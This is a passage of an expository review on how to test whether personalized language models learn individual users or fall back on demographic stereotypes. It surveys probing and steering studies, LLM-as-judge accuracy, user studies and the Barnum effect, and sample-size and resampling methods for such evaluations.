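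But the three kinds of preference also differ in content, and the untypical ones may have been harder to spot in the conversations. Giving the same preference and conversation to a persona for whom that preference is typical would rule this out. GPT-5 also wrote the stereotypes, so the models in the test may share them more than other models would. The models were also right only 17.5% of the time when they had to tell someone else's preferences from the user's own.

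Earlier work found a similar weakness when models write in the voice of a persona. *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (2024) measured *steerability*, which is how readily a model takes on the views in its prompt, and found it 9.7% lower on average for personas whose views are unusual for their group. The gap was largest for political personas. *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (2026) describes the same failure in a newer method. Given a persona who is socially liberal but supports military spending, the model often writes as a consistent partisan instead. The paper suggests that the method's training may be partly responsible, since it rewards consistency and may penalise contradictions that real people have.

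*Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) sets personal preferences against local customs. In one scenario, a guest at an Indian dinner would rather start while the food is hot, but the custom is to wait for the host. Mistral 7B almost always chose the custom, even when both people in the scenario preferred the alternative. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-5.4 mini allowed the preference much more often. Following a custom isn't necessarily stereotyping, because a guest may care about what the host expects. The models also allowed preferences more readily in Western and Latin American settings than in East or South Asian ones, which is stronger evidence of stereotyping. Country shifted the choices by 7.8%, compared with 1% for age and 0.7% for gender. But the customs also differed between countries, so some of the shift may be justified.

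### Guessing a group from hobbies

A user's interests can also conflict with the group they say they belong to. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) studied this conflict in three small models: Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. They used templates to build 14,000 conversations covering 13 groups defined by age, gender, race and socioeconomic status. Each user introduces themselves, with or without stating their group, and then makes six requests about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits. The topics are either neutral, such as bread, or stereotypical of some group, such as miso soup or beer.

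The researchers read the model's guess from its activations, the lists of numbers that represent the text inside the model. At several points in a conversation, they inserted the words "I think the gender of this user is" (or "race", and so on) and recorded the activations. A simple classifier called a probe then computed a weighted sum of these numbers for each group and chose the group with the highest sum.

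Neplenbroek and colleagues trained the probes only on introductions that either stated a group or gave no information, so the probes couldn't have learned any link between hobbies and groups from their own training. On introductions, the probes' accuracy reached 100% by the middle layers of each model. The researchers also checked which group's name the model assigned the highest probability as the next word. Finally, they had the user ask questions, some direct ("What is my race?") and some indirect, such as a request for books about people from "my background".

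When users hadn't stated their race, stereotypically Asian topics raised the share of conversations in which Gemma's probe classified the user as Asian from 7.4% to 98.8%. For Llama, the share rose from zero to 24.6%. Direct questions would have missed this, because at most 2% of the answers named the stereotyped group. Indirect questions sometimes revealed it. For example, after a conversation on stereotypically Asian topics, Llama wrote a story about a festival in the user's culture that featured Korean street food and K-pop.

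Stating an identity weakened the effect but didn't always remove it. For non-binary users, white users and users with stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests, Gemma's probe predicted the stereotyped group in 56% to 74% of conversations and the group the user had stated in 24% to 39%. Llama's probe predicted the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of conversations. When the topics were neutral, Llama's probes still identified the stated group over 90% of the time, so the model hadn't simply lost the information from the introduction.

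The wrong guess about gender also appeared in Gemma's answers. Stereotypical topics made Gemma name the wrong gender 8 to 26 percentage points more often when it answered indirect questions.

These conversations have six stereotypical requests in a row, which makes them much more stereotypical than ordinary ones, and a different cue for the same group might have had a different effect. The probes may also be less reliable later in a conversation than on the introductions they were trained on. In neutral conversations where the user's age was unknown, for example, the results for Llama and Gemma drifted toward "child". A probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. The indirect questions help show whether it does, but they ask for something related to the user's identity, so we can't infer from them that a wrong guess would change an answer about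 mortgages.

### Changing the guess inside the model

To test whether the activations matter, Neplenbroek and colleagues altered them while the model was answering:

new activations = old activations + N × (the probe's weights for a chosen group)

A larger N pushes the model harder toward that group. When the researchers pushed toward the group the user had stated, that group's name became the most likely one in more than 77% of conversations, and for many groups this happened in every conversation. The models also mentioned the stated group more often in their answers. When N was too large, the answers consisted only of the group's name.

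The intervention changed the answers, so the direction the probe found influences what the model writes. But the intervention only replaces a wrong group with the right one. A man who likes clothing design might now get advice suited to a typical man, although his hobby is better evidence of what he wants.

When users haven't stated a group, it would be better for the model to respond to their interests and assume nothing else about them. The researchers tried to achieve this by pushing the model toward the probe's "no information" class, but the attempt mostly failed. Its answers to indirect questions named the stereotyped group even more often than before. At least with this method, correcting a guess was easier than preventing one.

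### Reversing a written preference

Wang and colleagues tested the other half of the two-by-two design by reversing the user's preference, for example from option A to option B, while keeping the rest of the profile the same. The response switched sides in 94.8% of cases. They count this as a fault because the models should have answered neutrally but instead favoured the user's preferred option.

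The preference effect was very large in this test. The surrounding analysis used questions that had already produced biased answers, so the rate may be lower for ordinary requests. The test also reversed only the preference and not the demographic attributes, so it can't show how large the attributes' effect is by comparison. Wang and colleagues also repeated 1,000 questions with 20 different profiles or other user contexts. The model took the user's side in at least three quarters of these contexts for 57.8% of the questions, and in a quarter or fewer for only 5.5%. Whether the model took sides apparently depended little on whose profile it was given, and the written preference largely decided which side it took.

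Following a written preference is weak evidence that a model has learned about a person, because someone else has already worked out what that person likes. If Ana's profile contains the words "prefers short answers", the model only has to read and follow them. It would do the same if the words were false or came from Marta's profile by mistake.

Inferring the preference from behavior is harder than reading a written one. If Ana has replied "shorter, please" to three long answers, the model has to infer that she wants shorter answers in general, not just on those subjects, and apply that to a new question. It also has to allow for other causes, such as her reading on her phone that day. To test this, researchers could delete the written preference and reverse the behavior, so that Ana asks for more detail each time. If the next answer stays the same length, the model hasn't learned from what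 she did.

The results from *PersonaMem-v2* suggest that this is much harder for models. Accuracy was below 50% even for stereotypical preferences when users mostly hadn't stated them. The tasks and measures differ too much to compare this result directly with the 94.8%, but a developer who tested only written preferences could easily overestimate what a model learns about its users.

### When the user asks the model to use their group

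Sometimes the user wants the model to consider their age or gender, and ignoring it would be a mistake. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues, 2026) examined this in eight models that take speech as input and can detect such attributes from a voice. It counted the use of age or gender as personalization only if the prompt requested it. In the two-by-two design, the request replaces the preference. In a good model, the attribute should have a large effect when the prompt requests its use and no effect otherwise, so the interaction should be large.

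For gender, a model in the personalization test had to pick the answer that matched the speaker, such as a men's or a women's razor. In the stereotyping test, it chose between a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical continuation without being told to match the speaker. An unbiased model should choose each about half the time. Models that did better at personalization tended to stereotype more. The pattern is loose and comes from only eight models, but it would appear if some models use gender more than others whether or not they are asked to.

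Recognising an attribute wasn't enough to use it properly.

| Average over eight models | Female speakers | Male speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Model identified the gender from the voice | 95.2% | 83.2% |
| Model picked the matching health answer | 82.6% | 31.9% |
| Model picked the matching product | 66.4% | 51.1% |

Even the good results for women mostly reflect a default toward female answers. Given only a transcript with no sign of gender, the language models inside these systems picked the female health answer 77.9% of the time and the female product 58.5% of the time.

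Stating the speaker's gender in writing raised personalization sharply for both groups, but it also increased stereotypical choices by 4.7 percentage points for female speakers and 3.4 for male speakers. Written age labels increased them more, by 20.1 points for elderly speakers and 9.2 for young ones. Qwen3-Omni recognised elderly speakers 88.1% of the time and chose the stereotypical continuation for them in 53.1% of cases, which looks almost unbiased. That share rose to 85.3% when their age was given in writing. A balanced score may mean only that a model hasn't connected the voice with its stereotypes, so a model that makes better use of voice cues could be more biased.

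These two tests used only synthetic voices, and neither included a personal preference that conflicted with the speaker's group. The results show how poorly the models controlled their use of an attribute, but not whether evidence about the individual would have overruled it.

### Adding evidence one piece at a time

All of these tests compare a model's answers at one or a few points. A fuller test would start with a profile alone, add one of the user's own choices at a time, and measure how far each prediction has moved from the group average toward the person:

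weight on the person = (group average − prediction) / (group average − person's own average)

In the earlier example, where Ana's group averages 64 and her own sixteen ratings average 40, the ideal weight was 0.8. A model that predicts 58 has a weight of only 0.25, so it still relies mainly on the group. Plotting the weight against the number of ratings gives an evidence-accumulation curve. The test needs users like Ana, whose ratings are far from the group average, because for someone close to it both differences are near zero and the weight means little.

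No published study appears to have drawn this curve for a language model's guesses about a demographic group. Several have measured related quantities, usually accuracy. *P-GenRM* (2026), which describes a personalized reward model, reports 59.8% accuracy with one past comparison per user, 64.6% with two, 72.7% with three and 72.5% with four. Most of the benefit apparently comes early. But accuracy could also rise because the examples teach the model what people in general prefer, and the experiment had no control that used other users' examples.

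*Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?* (2024) also found that an older GPT model benefited little from a longer history of a user's choices. For most of the kinds of preference tested, its recommendations were no closer to the ideal after 125 choices than after 5, whereas a good learner would have kept improving.

*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh et al., 2026) compares models with an ideal learner that updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule. A simulated user belongs to one of four types, each with its own taste in movies. The model receives descriptions of all four types, then 50 of the user's ratings, one at a time. The movies have no titles or genres, so the model can't rely on stereotypes about who watches what. As the ratings arrive, the model estimates the user's type and predicts their rating of another movie.

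The table shows the smallest and largest models from each of the two families in the study. Mismatch is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's probabilities and the ideal ones, and ranges from 0 (identical) to 100 (no overlap).

| Model | Mismatch for the user's type | Mismatch for the next rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 61.4 | 28.1 |
| Llama 70B | 45.4 | 53.0 |
| Qwen 3B | 61.3 | 36.7 |
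| Qwen 32B | 47.3 | 65.7 |

The larger models were better at inferring the user's type but worse at estimating how likely each rating was. Overconfidence may be one reason. In a simpler task with a biased coin, small models stayed too close to 50% and large ones often went too far toward 0 or 100%. Telling a model which type it had inferred improved some of its rating predictions, so it had apparently not been using everything it had inferred. The ideal learner had more detailed descriptions of the four types than the models did, so some mismatch between them was unavoidable. The models tested are older open models with at most 70 billion parameters, and today's best may do better.

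A model's recommendations alone would not reveal this kind of failure. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) uses a task with five rounds, in each of which an assistant recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user preferred. The paper separates the assistant's beliefs about the user, the probabilities those beliefs give to each flight, and the flight it recommends. An assistant can keep recommending the same flight after its beliefs have changed a lot, so a test should record the probabilities as well.

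Another approach uses a language model only for the first guess. In *Agentic-Priors*, Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026) give a model a short description of a new user, such as a female commuter aged 39–54 with a certain income. The model estimates, for example, how much she would pay to save an hour of travel. A standard statistical method then revises the estimate after each of her real choices.

In seven datasets on subjects such as travel, cars and beer, before any choices were known, this first guess improved accuracy by 5 to 40 percentage points over a start with no information. On most of the datasets, however, a guess made without the user's description improved accuracy almost as much. The benefit came mainly from the model's information about the task and only a little from the user's characteristics. Using the language model to process the past choices was never significantly better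 than using the statistical method, and was up to 18 points less accurate.

Arcanjo and colleagues also asked the language model how uncertain its guesses were. The ranges it gave had to be made about 16 times wider to be useful. A system that used such ranges without widening them would hardly learn from the user. In Ana's example, if the assumed spread within her group were 16 times too small, the ideal weight on her own ratings after she had given sixteen would fall from 0.8 to about 0.015. The prediction would stay at 63.6, almost exactly the group average.

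## What do studies with real users add?

Most of the tests so far compare a model's output with a record of what someone wanted, such as past ratings or survey answers. Researchers can also show Ana two answers about mortgages and ask which she prefers. *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (Dong, Hu and Collier, 2024) calls this first-person evaluation. In third-person evaluation, someone else reads a description of Ana and judges on her behalf. Ana is the best available judge of her own preferences because she knows things that no record contains, such as that she already understands interest rates.

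Outsiders often misjudge how a person would respond because the profiles they work from leave out too much. Dong and colleagues took 300 questions from an opinion survey and had three people guess, from each respondent's profile, which of two answers the respondent had given. The majority guess was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* (2026), people chose between generic replies and replies written from an AI-inferred profile of them. Some preferred the generic replies because the personalized ones sounded more excited than they themselves would at work, which a rater with only the profile could hardly have known.

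Outside raters are more useful when the answer doesn't depend on private taste. They can tell whether a conversation supports a claim about the user or whether a response follows a written preference. That is why people and a model judge agreed almost perfectly when Ma and colleagues gave them the same rubrics.

Users' own verdicts have limits too. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 participants from the PRISM study and had them rate and rank the same four conversations. The highest-rated conversation was ranked first only 68.8% of the time. People are also inconsistent when they repeat a survey weeks later. The participants gave higher ratings to responses that flattered them or agreed with them too readily. Their verdicts are evidence of what they like, which may differ from what is true or good for them.

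### Real histories judged by strangers

*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* splits personalization into three stages. A model extracts facts about a user from past conversations, selects the facts that matter for a new question, and uses them in its answer. The study draws on 550 real conversations from 50 users and compares model outputs with human judgments at each stage.

Three paid raters, recruited separately, made all the judgments in the main study, rather than the users themselves. The users' conversations came from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, and the researchers identified users only by a scrambled internet address.

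In the first stage, Llama 3.3 70B listed attributes such as "user is a Java developer", and the raters compared each one with the conversation it came from. They found an additional 22% of the attributes doubtful or wrong when the conversations were real instead of synthetic. GPT-5.4 then sorted 1,225 doubtful attributes by their main fault. In 53.9% of cases, Llama had generalised from too little evidence, for instance by concluding from one translation request that someone was learning French. In another 16.1%, it had mistaken details of the task for facts about the user, for instance by recording that the user had five years of marketing experience because a fictional cover letter said so.

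Outsiders can judge reasonably well whether the evidence supports an attribute, because they see the same evidence as the model. They can tell that one translation is weak evidence that a user is learning French, but not whether the user is learning it. Many of the errors were easy to fix. In a small trial with 250 attributes, a classifier trained on the raters' verdicts flagged doubtful attributes for the model to revise, and the share that people accepted rose from 58% to over 90%.

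In the second stage, the raters and five models judged whether each of 3,969 attributes should affect the answer to a particular question. Each rater answered yes about 20% of the time, and the models 40–60% of the time. For a question about the difference between a mode and a scale in music, one small model marked the user's creativity as relevant. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.60 among the models, 0.43 among the raters, and 0.30 between models and raters. Agreement among several model judges is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

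The questions in this stage came from a different dataset, so the users had never asked them. The raters could judge whether an attribute seemed relevant, but a particular user might have wanted the model to use more or less of their history.

In the third stage, the models wrote one generic answer and one that used the attributes the raters had considered relevant. The raters compared the two on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 meant no preference. They rated the personalized answer the same as or worse than the generic one in 54.6% of cases, though the average rating of 3.18 slightly favoured personalization. Model judges favoured it more strongly, with average ratings between 3.41 and 4.02.

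The model judges' scores correlated with the raters' average at between 0.11 and 0.38. That looks poor, but the raters' scores correlated with one another at only about 0.33. If r is the correlation between two raters, another rater of the same kind should correlate with the average of three at about

r / √((1 + 2r) / 3)

which is 0.44 here. The best model judges were therefore not much worse than another stranger would have been. We don't know how well either would have predicted the users' own verdicts.

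The raters also judged the answers for one attribute at a time. Someone deciding which answer suits "a Java developer" must imagine what Java developers generally like, so the procedure encourages guesses based on the group. It is still useful for finding mechanical personalization, such as an answer that opens by mentioning the user's interests and then continues as it would for anyone. The raters were almost indifferent to such mentions, but several of the model judges favored answers that included them. Models that mentioned attributes more often in their own answers also tended to favor such mentions more as judges, with a correlation of 0.90 across only five models.

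### The same question in 800 accounts

For *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) had 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users paste 13 questions into their own accounts, each in a new chat, and copy back the answers. The participants were equal numbers of Black women, Black men, White women and White men in the United States. For comparison, the researchers repeatedly asked GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash the same questions with no account or history, which is how most benchmarks work.

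On all nine questions that asked for recommendations, such as films, restaurants or college majors, answers varied more in real users' accounts than without an account. When asked for companies the user might like, the models used without an account named Tesla 93% of the time and Patagonia 91%, compared with 35% and 37% in users' accounts. Answers to two medical exam questions also varied more, although Wang and colleagues had deliberately picked questions to which the models already gave inconsistent answers.

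The published article doesn't break the answers down by group, so we can't say whether the variation followed race and gender or differed from person to person. One could compare how much the recommendations overlap within and between groups, but each participant asked each question only once, so the data can't separate stable individual differences from the randomness of a single answer. The apps may also give the model hidden instructions or the user's location, which would change the answers without any knowledge of the user's tastes.

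More varied recommendations aren't a sign of good personalization, since attaching invented profiles to the questions usually produced even more variety than real accounts did. Answers also changed when Wang and colleagues put random strangers' chats before 514 exam questions. For 23% of the questions, GPT-4o mini gave at least one answer that it had never given in ten runs without a history. The study shows that a benchmark without user histories may not predict what users see, but the researchers didn't ask participants whether the recommendations suited them. Half of those who started the survey also dropped out, some because they were reluctant to log in to an account.

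### Language models as judges of personal preference

Asking users is slow and expensive, so researchers often have a language model judge instead. Dong and colleagues gave four models a persona and two responses, and checked the models' choices against what the real person had chosen or written. GPT-4 was right 63.5% of the time on the opinion survey, 59.1% on reactions to upsetting news and 72.8% on PRISM. On the 300 survey questions that people also tried, GPT-4 was right about as often as they were (62.3% versus 63.3%).

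The personas contributed little to GPT-4's accuracy on PRISM. By the paper's counts, GPT-4 chose correctly in 720 of 991 cases with the full persona and in 723 of 995 when given only the participant's religion, or 72.7% both times. Dong and colleagues explain that one response was often so much better that the persona hardly mattered. On the opinion survey, where neither answer is better in general, accuracy fell from 63.4% with the full persona to 58.8% with religion alone.

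They also asked the models how certain they were. When GPT-4 rated its certainty at 80 or more out of 100, it was right 80.4% of the time on the survey, but this covered only 16% of the questions. Keeping only those cases makes a judge more accurate, but the remaining questions may be mostly ones where group membership predicts the answer well.

A judge that knows only someone's group can rank systems in the wrong order. Suppose 65% of users with Ana's profile prefer long answers. A judge that always picks the long answer for them will agree with 65% of their real choices, slightly better than GPT-4 did on the survey. But it will also rank an assistant that gives all these users long answers above one that gives each user the length they actually prefer.

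| Illustrative figures | Approved by the judge | Preferred by the users |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers for everyone | 100% | 65% |
| Each user's preferred length | 65% | 100% |

More recent work shows that a profile can bring a judge closer to real choices, at least on some matters. In *UXBench Pro*, Hong, Lei and colleagues (2026) used logs from a Chinese AI assistant to build profiles with seven parts: age, region, schooling, stage of life, device type, how heavily the person uses the assistant, and how often they like or dislike its responses. They tested judges on 800 pairs of responses. In each pair, the user had either picked one response or asked for a replacement, which the researchers assumed was better. A judge trained on such choices scored 76.9% without the profile and 81.9% with it. Eighteen general-purpose models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, scored between 55% and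 65% without the profile.

The profile improved accuracy almost only for pairs that differed mainly in style, where the average gain across all 19 judges was 10.7 points. For pairs where the choice depended on the user's current situation, underlying need or long-term preference, the average change was between −1.9 and +1.7 points. Ten hired annotators matched the users' choices 82.7% of the time, apparently without seeing the profiles. Most of these choices were therefore predictable from the conversation and the responses, unlike the answers in Dong and colleagues' survey.

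Hong and colleagues also included a wrong-user control for the judge. The judge compared answers that assistants had written with and without the user's profile. It preferred the answer written without the profile in 62.5% of comparisons when it was given no profile, and in 54.8% when it was given the user's. Scrambling the profile removed 57% of that 7.7-point shift, so the other 43% came from having any profile in the prompt. The part that depended on the right profile may also be group knowledge, since the judge can't distinguish two users whose seven entries are the same.

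Judges can also look accurate overall but fail on individuals. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each of their participants, using the person's demographics and stated values and preferences. When shown the four conversations the participant had held, GPT-4o picked their favourite 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. When it first held its own conversations with the models, it picked the favourite 32.3% of the time. Yet across all participants, its estimates of the four models' popularity correlated with the human ones at 0.98 or more. The order of the models also strongly influenced GPT-4o. In its own conversations, it ranked the first model best 44.9% of the time and the last 7.2%, though the order was random.

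None of these studies directly measures how much a judge with a persona rewards stereotypes. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) warns that a demographic profile could move a judge toward a group's real judgments or away from them. But even a judge that knew a group's real preferences perfectly would produce the wrong ranking in the table. Researchers could measure this effect by taking pairs that real users have judged and reporting the judge's accuracy separately for users whose choice was typical of their group and users whose choice was not.

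### Feeling known

Asking users whether a system knows them creates a different problem, because people tend to accept generic descriptions as personal. Psychologists call this the Barnum effect. In 1949, the psychologist Bertram Forer described giving his students a personality test and then a supposedly individual description. Every student got the same text, which Forer had taken largely from an astrology book. It said, for example, that they were sociable at some times and reserved at others. On average, the students rated its accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5.

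This effect carries over to AI. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) found that people judged fictitious AI predictions more valid and more personalized when the predictions were positive. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (Matšenas, Lello and colleagues, 2026), a language model inferred the personalities of 33 people from short chats. Participants rated the accuracy of these profiles at about 4 out of 5, the same as their results from a standard questionnaire. But the personality scores from the two methods correlated at only 0.38 to 0.58, so the profiles often disagreed. Nobody rated a stranger's profile for comparison, and Forer's students gave a similar rating to a text that contained nothing about them.

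People also tend to call a response personalized because they like it. In *PRISM-X*, participants picked the response they preferred and the one that felt most personalized, and the two choices matched in 79.4% of trials. Participants found a model with their real profile in its prompt less personalized than a generic model with no information about them, probably in part because the model with the profile gave shorter responses. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), participants chose which of two replies felt more appropriate. The paper takes the result as a sign that they could detect personalization, although the system had tailored the personalized replies to invented people.

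A control group shows how much of this feeling arises without personalization. In *Vibe Interventions* (2026), 41.7% of participants with a tailored app commented that it reflected their interests or motivations, but so did 11.7% of those with an untailored app. Only the difference of 30 percentage points can count as evidence for the tailoring.

Feeling known doesn't guarantee satisfaction either. In *Tailored to you*, 992 people discussed relationships with an assistant on five days. Those whose assistant used their survey answers or earlier conversations clearly noticed the personalization, but they didn't rate the assistant as more useful or competent than the control group did. After the first session, they were also less inclined than the control group to follow its advice. This was true even of the group whose assistant relied on earlier conversations, although it had none to use yet.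 Its instructions to personalize may have changed how it talked.

### A blind comparison with a stranger's history

A better study would show Ana three answers to her own question, in random order and without labels, and ask which she prefers instead of asking whether the assistant knows her. The assistant would write one answer using her history, one using the history of a stranger with the same demographics but not necessarily the same tastes, and one using no history.

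| Result across many users | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| All three answers do equally well | The history made no difference that users noticed |
| Own and stranger's history do equally well, and both beat no history | Group knowledge, or a benefit from having any history |
| Own history beats both alternatives | Information about the person beyond their demographics |
| Own history beats the stranger's but not no history | The stranger's history did harm, and the user's own added nothing |

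The comparison has to stay blind. If an answer mentions Ana's night shifts, she will know which history it came from, and if it mentions a dog she doesn't own, she will reject it for that reason. Researchers could tell the model to adapt its content and style without referring to the history. They should also check whether the answers differ in length, because in *PRISM-X*, each additional 100 characters in a first response raised the odds of a participant choosing it by 57%. A preference for long answers can be personal, but if nearly everyone shares it, Ana may choose the longer answer even if it isn't better suited to her in particular.

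Demographic similarity can affect users' judgments even when nobody intends it to. In *When a Story Feels Like Mine* (2026), older adults rated personalized health stories as more relevant than other stories. Of the 29 participants, 8 explicitly identified the personalization, while 12 mentioned demographic similarities with the person in the story. A story written for someone else of the same age and background might have been rated nearly as relevant.

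*PRISM-X* comes closest to the three-way design. Two years after giving the ratings that the researchers used for training, participants talked to four models side by side without knowing which was which. The base model was Llama 3.1 8B, though some prompted versions used a larger Llama.

| Model | Chosen after the first response | Rating compared with the generic model (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
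| Trained on everyone's ratings, with an individual setting for each user | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Trained on everyone's ratings, the same for all users | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Generic | 22.0% | – |
| Generic, with the user's profile in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

About three quarters of the gain in ratings came from learning what PRISM's participants like in general. The individual version added another 1.5 points, which was statistically significant. But after the full conversations, participants did not rank it first significantly more often than the shared version.

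Some profiles contained only demographics, and others added a summary of the person's past preferences. Models given only demographics received an average rating of 52, and those also given the summary received 59, about the same as the generic model. Demographics may therefore have made the answers worse, and the summary may only have offset that effect. But the prompted models were small and wrote shorter responses, and Kirk and colleagues describe the differences between their prompting conditions as minimal.

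The two trained models differed in training method as well as in what they knew about the user, so the 1.5 points may not all come from knowledge of the person. Kirk and colleagues could test this by adding a condition in which the individual version uses the setting of another participant of the same age, gender and country.

*Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) measured whether the text of an assistant's replies to each older adult resembled what that person had said about themselves more than what other participants had said. It did not ask for people's judgments. The effects were small, and only three of six session types showed one after correction for multiple tests.

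Detecting a small effect requires a large study. If users preferred the answer based on their own history over the one based on a stranger's in 55% of comparisons, researchers would need about 780 independent comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting that preference. Hong and colleagues cite a review of 548 user-experience studies in which the median number of participants was 20. With 20 people, each would have to make about 39 comparisons, or more if each person's choices tend to be similar.

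## How can the tests be combined in one evaluation?

Each of the earlier controls rules out one or two simpler explanations, but their results are hard to combine when they come from different people and questions. A developer who wants to know whether an assistant with memory has learned its users would do better to score several predictors on the same held-out users, starting with one that knows nothing about the user and ending with the user's own answers.

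### A ladder of predictors

The developer recruits people who use the assistant and agree to share their histories. Each person sees 40 pairs of answers to common questions, such as how a fixed-rate mortgage works, and picks the answer they prefer in each pair. About four weeks later, they judge the same pairs again. The developer scores each predictor on how well it predicts people's second-session picks for 20 of the pairs. A separate set of users provides the training data. The accuracies in the table are invented.

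| Predictor | What it uses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Population average | The answer that most other people picked | 60% |
| Stated demographics | The user's replies to a questionnaire | 62% |
| Inferred demographics | Group attributes that a model guesses from the user's history | 63% |
| Similar user's history | The history of someone with the same demographics and similar topics | 64% |
| User's own history | Everything the user wrote before the study | 68% |
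| User's own repeated answers | The user's pick four weeks earlier | 78% |

For Ana, the similar user could be Marta, provided that she asks the assistant about similar subjects.

The four predictors in the middle should be the same model, trained separately for each kind of information, so that only the information differs. A developer who can't retrain the assistant can put the information in its prompt instead. In that case, the evaluation also needs a run with the memory switched off, because the population average draws on other people's picks, which the assistant hasn't been given. If the assistant stores notes, it should predict once from the notes and once from the full history, since notes can leave out information about taste.

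The example gives three results:

headline gain = 68 − 60 = 8 points

gain over a similar user = 68 − 64 = 4 points

share of the remaining gap = 4 / (78 − 64) = 29%

The model can therefore achieve half of the headline gain without information about the particular person. The developer should always use the best impersonal predictor as the baseline. If a similar user's history had misled the model and scored only 58%, the baseline would be the inferred demographics, at 63%.

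A predictor could score above 78%, because the earlier picks contain noise too. If someone picks the long answer with a probability of 0.874 each time, their two picks agree 78% of the time, but always predicting the long answer is right 87% of the time. A perfect predictor could score from 78% to 87%, depending on how the noise is spread across the pairs. The 4 points are therefore between 17% and 29% of the points available.

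A history can also raise a score just by helping the model give valid replies. In Gupta's movie test, the Phi model gave an invalid reply for 59 of 200 users when it had no history, but for only one when it had a history. Evaluators should count invalid replies separately for each predictor.

### Why the model should also guess the demographics

A history may help only because it reveals the user's group. Ana has never told the assistant her age or job, but she has asked about night shifts, nursing exams and a first mortgage. A model could conclude that she is a nurse in her thirties and give her the answer that women in that group usually like. If the questionnaire left out her job, comparing her history only with the questionnaire wouldn't show that the model was relying on her group.

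Chat histories reveal a lot about users' demographics. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected the full ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed every message that a model had flagged as stating a demographic attribute, then asked Llama 3.3 70B to guess each user's country, gender and age bracket from the rest. Its F1 scores were 0.86, 0.76 and 0.51, compared with 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23 for always guessing the largest class. For the typical user, the model needed only the first 5% of messages to guess country and gender correctly, and its guesses didn't change afterwards. Among 212 of the Indian participants, it also inferred education (0.78) and religion (0.71), which many questionnaires omit.

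To build the inferred-demographics baseline, the developer has a model read the user's history and fill in a fixed form with fields such as age, gender, country, education and religion. The model gives each entry a probability, such as a 70% chance that the user is a woman. The developer then discards the history and predicts the user's picks from the form alone. A field for "communication style" would let personal preferences into the baseline and make the history look less valuable than it is. With too few fields, some group knowledge would count as personal. Reporting results for both a short form and a long one shows how much the choice of fields affects them.

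The guesses are often systematically wrong. Llama identified only half of the women in the study as women, largely because it took technical questions as a sign of a man, and it placed none of the 59 users over 44 in the right age bracket. Misclassified users are useful in an evaluation. If the assistant gives a female programmer the answers men typically prefer, and her own picks differ, it is probably acting on a wrong guess about her gender. Her stated demographics alone would not reveal this.

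User studies have not covered this well either. *Tailored to you* told its assistant to use the information provided and not to speculate about other attributes, so its results apply only to attributes people had stated.

### How many users the evaluation needs

Every user is scored with every predictor, so we can subtract one accuracy from the other for each person and average the differences. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends such paired comparisons because some cases are hard for every predictor, and the subtraction removes much of that shared variation. The number of users needed is about

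n = (2.8 × s / δ)²

Here s is the standard deviation of the differences between users, and δ is the gap we want to detect. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of that size. With s = 0.32:

| Gap to detect | Users needed |
|---|---|
| 8 points | about 125 |
| 4 points | (2.8 × 0.32 / 0.04)² ≈ 500 |
| 2 points | about 2,000 |

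A study with 125 users could therefore confirm the overall gain in the example but would probably miss the part that comes from learning about the individual. Even with 500 users, the 95% interval around that 4-point part would run from about 1.2 to 6.8 points.

The value of 0.32 comes from Romanova and colleagues, who found a standard deviation of 0.323 when they compared a user's own history with a random user's on about five test articles per person. When they redistributed the results among users at random, the standard deviation was still 0.294, so most of the spread came from having so few articles. If the rest reflects real differences between people, four times as many articles would lower the standard deviation to about 0.20, and 200 users would be enough to detect 4 points. This makes 500 users a cautious figure for 20 scored pairs per person. Even with unlimited pairs, the test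 would still need about 90 users, because people would still differ in how much their history helps.

### Why users are the unit of resampling

With 500 users and 20 pairs each, the evaluation has 10,000 picks, but they are not 10,000 independent pieces of evidence. If the assistant has misunderstood Ana, it will probably get many of her picks wrong. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives the usual correction from survey research:

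design effect = 1 + ρ × (m − 1)

Here m is the number of answers per person, and ρ is the correlation between results from the same person. If ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 2.9, and the 10,000 picks give as much information as about 3,400 independent ones. Asking each person 100 questions instead of 20 would give five times as many picks but only a third more information. Miller found that ignoring this kind of clustering can make the standard error a third of what it should be.

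The simplest solution is to resample whole users. The developer draws 500 users at random from the 500, allowing repeats, keeps all of each drawn user's picks, and recalculates the gap. After 10,000 draws, the middle 95% of the gaps gives the interval. The interval accounts for chance in which people took part, but not in which questions they answered. If everyone judged the same 20 pairs, the result might be different with 20 other pairs.

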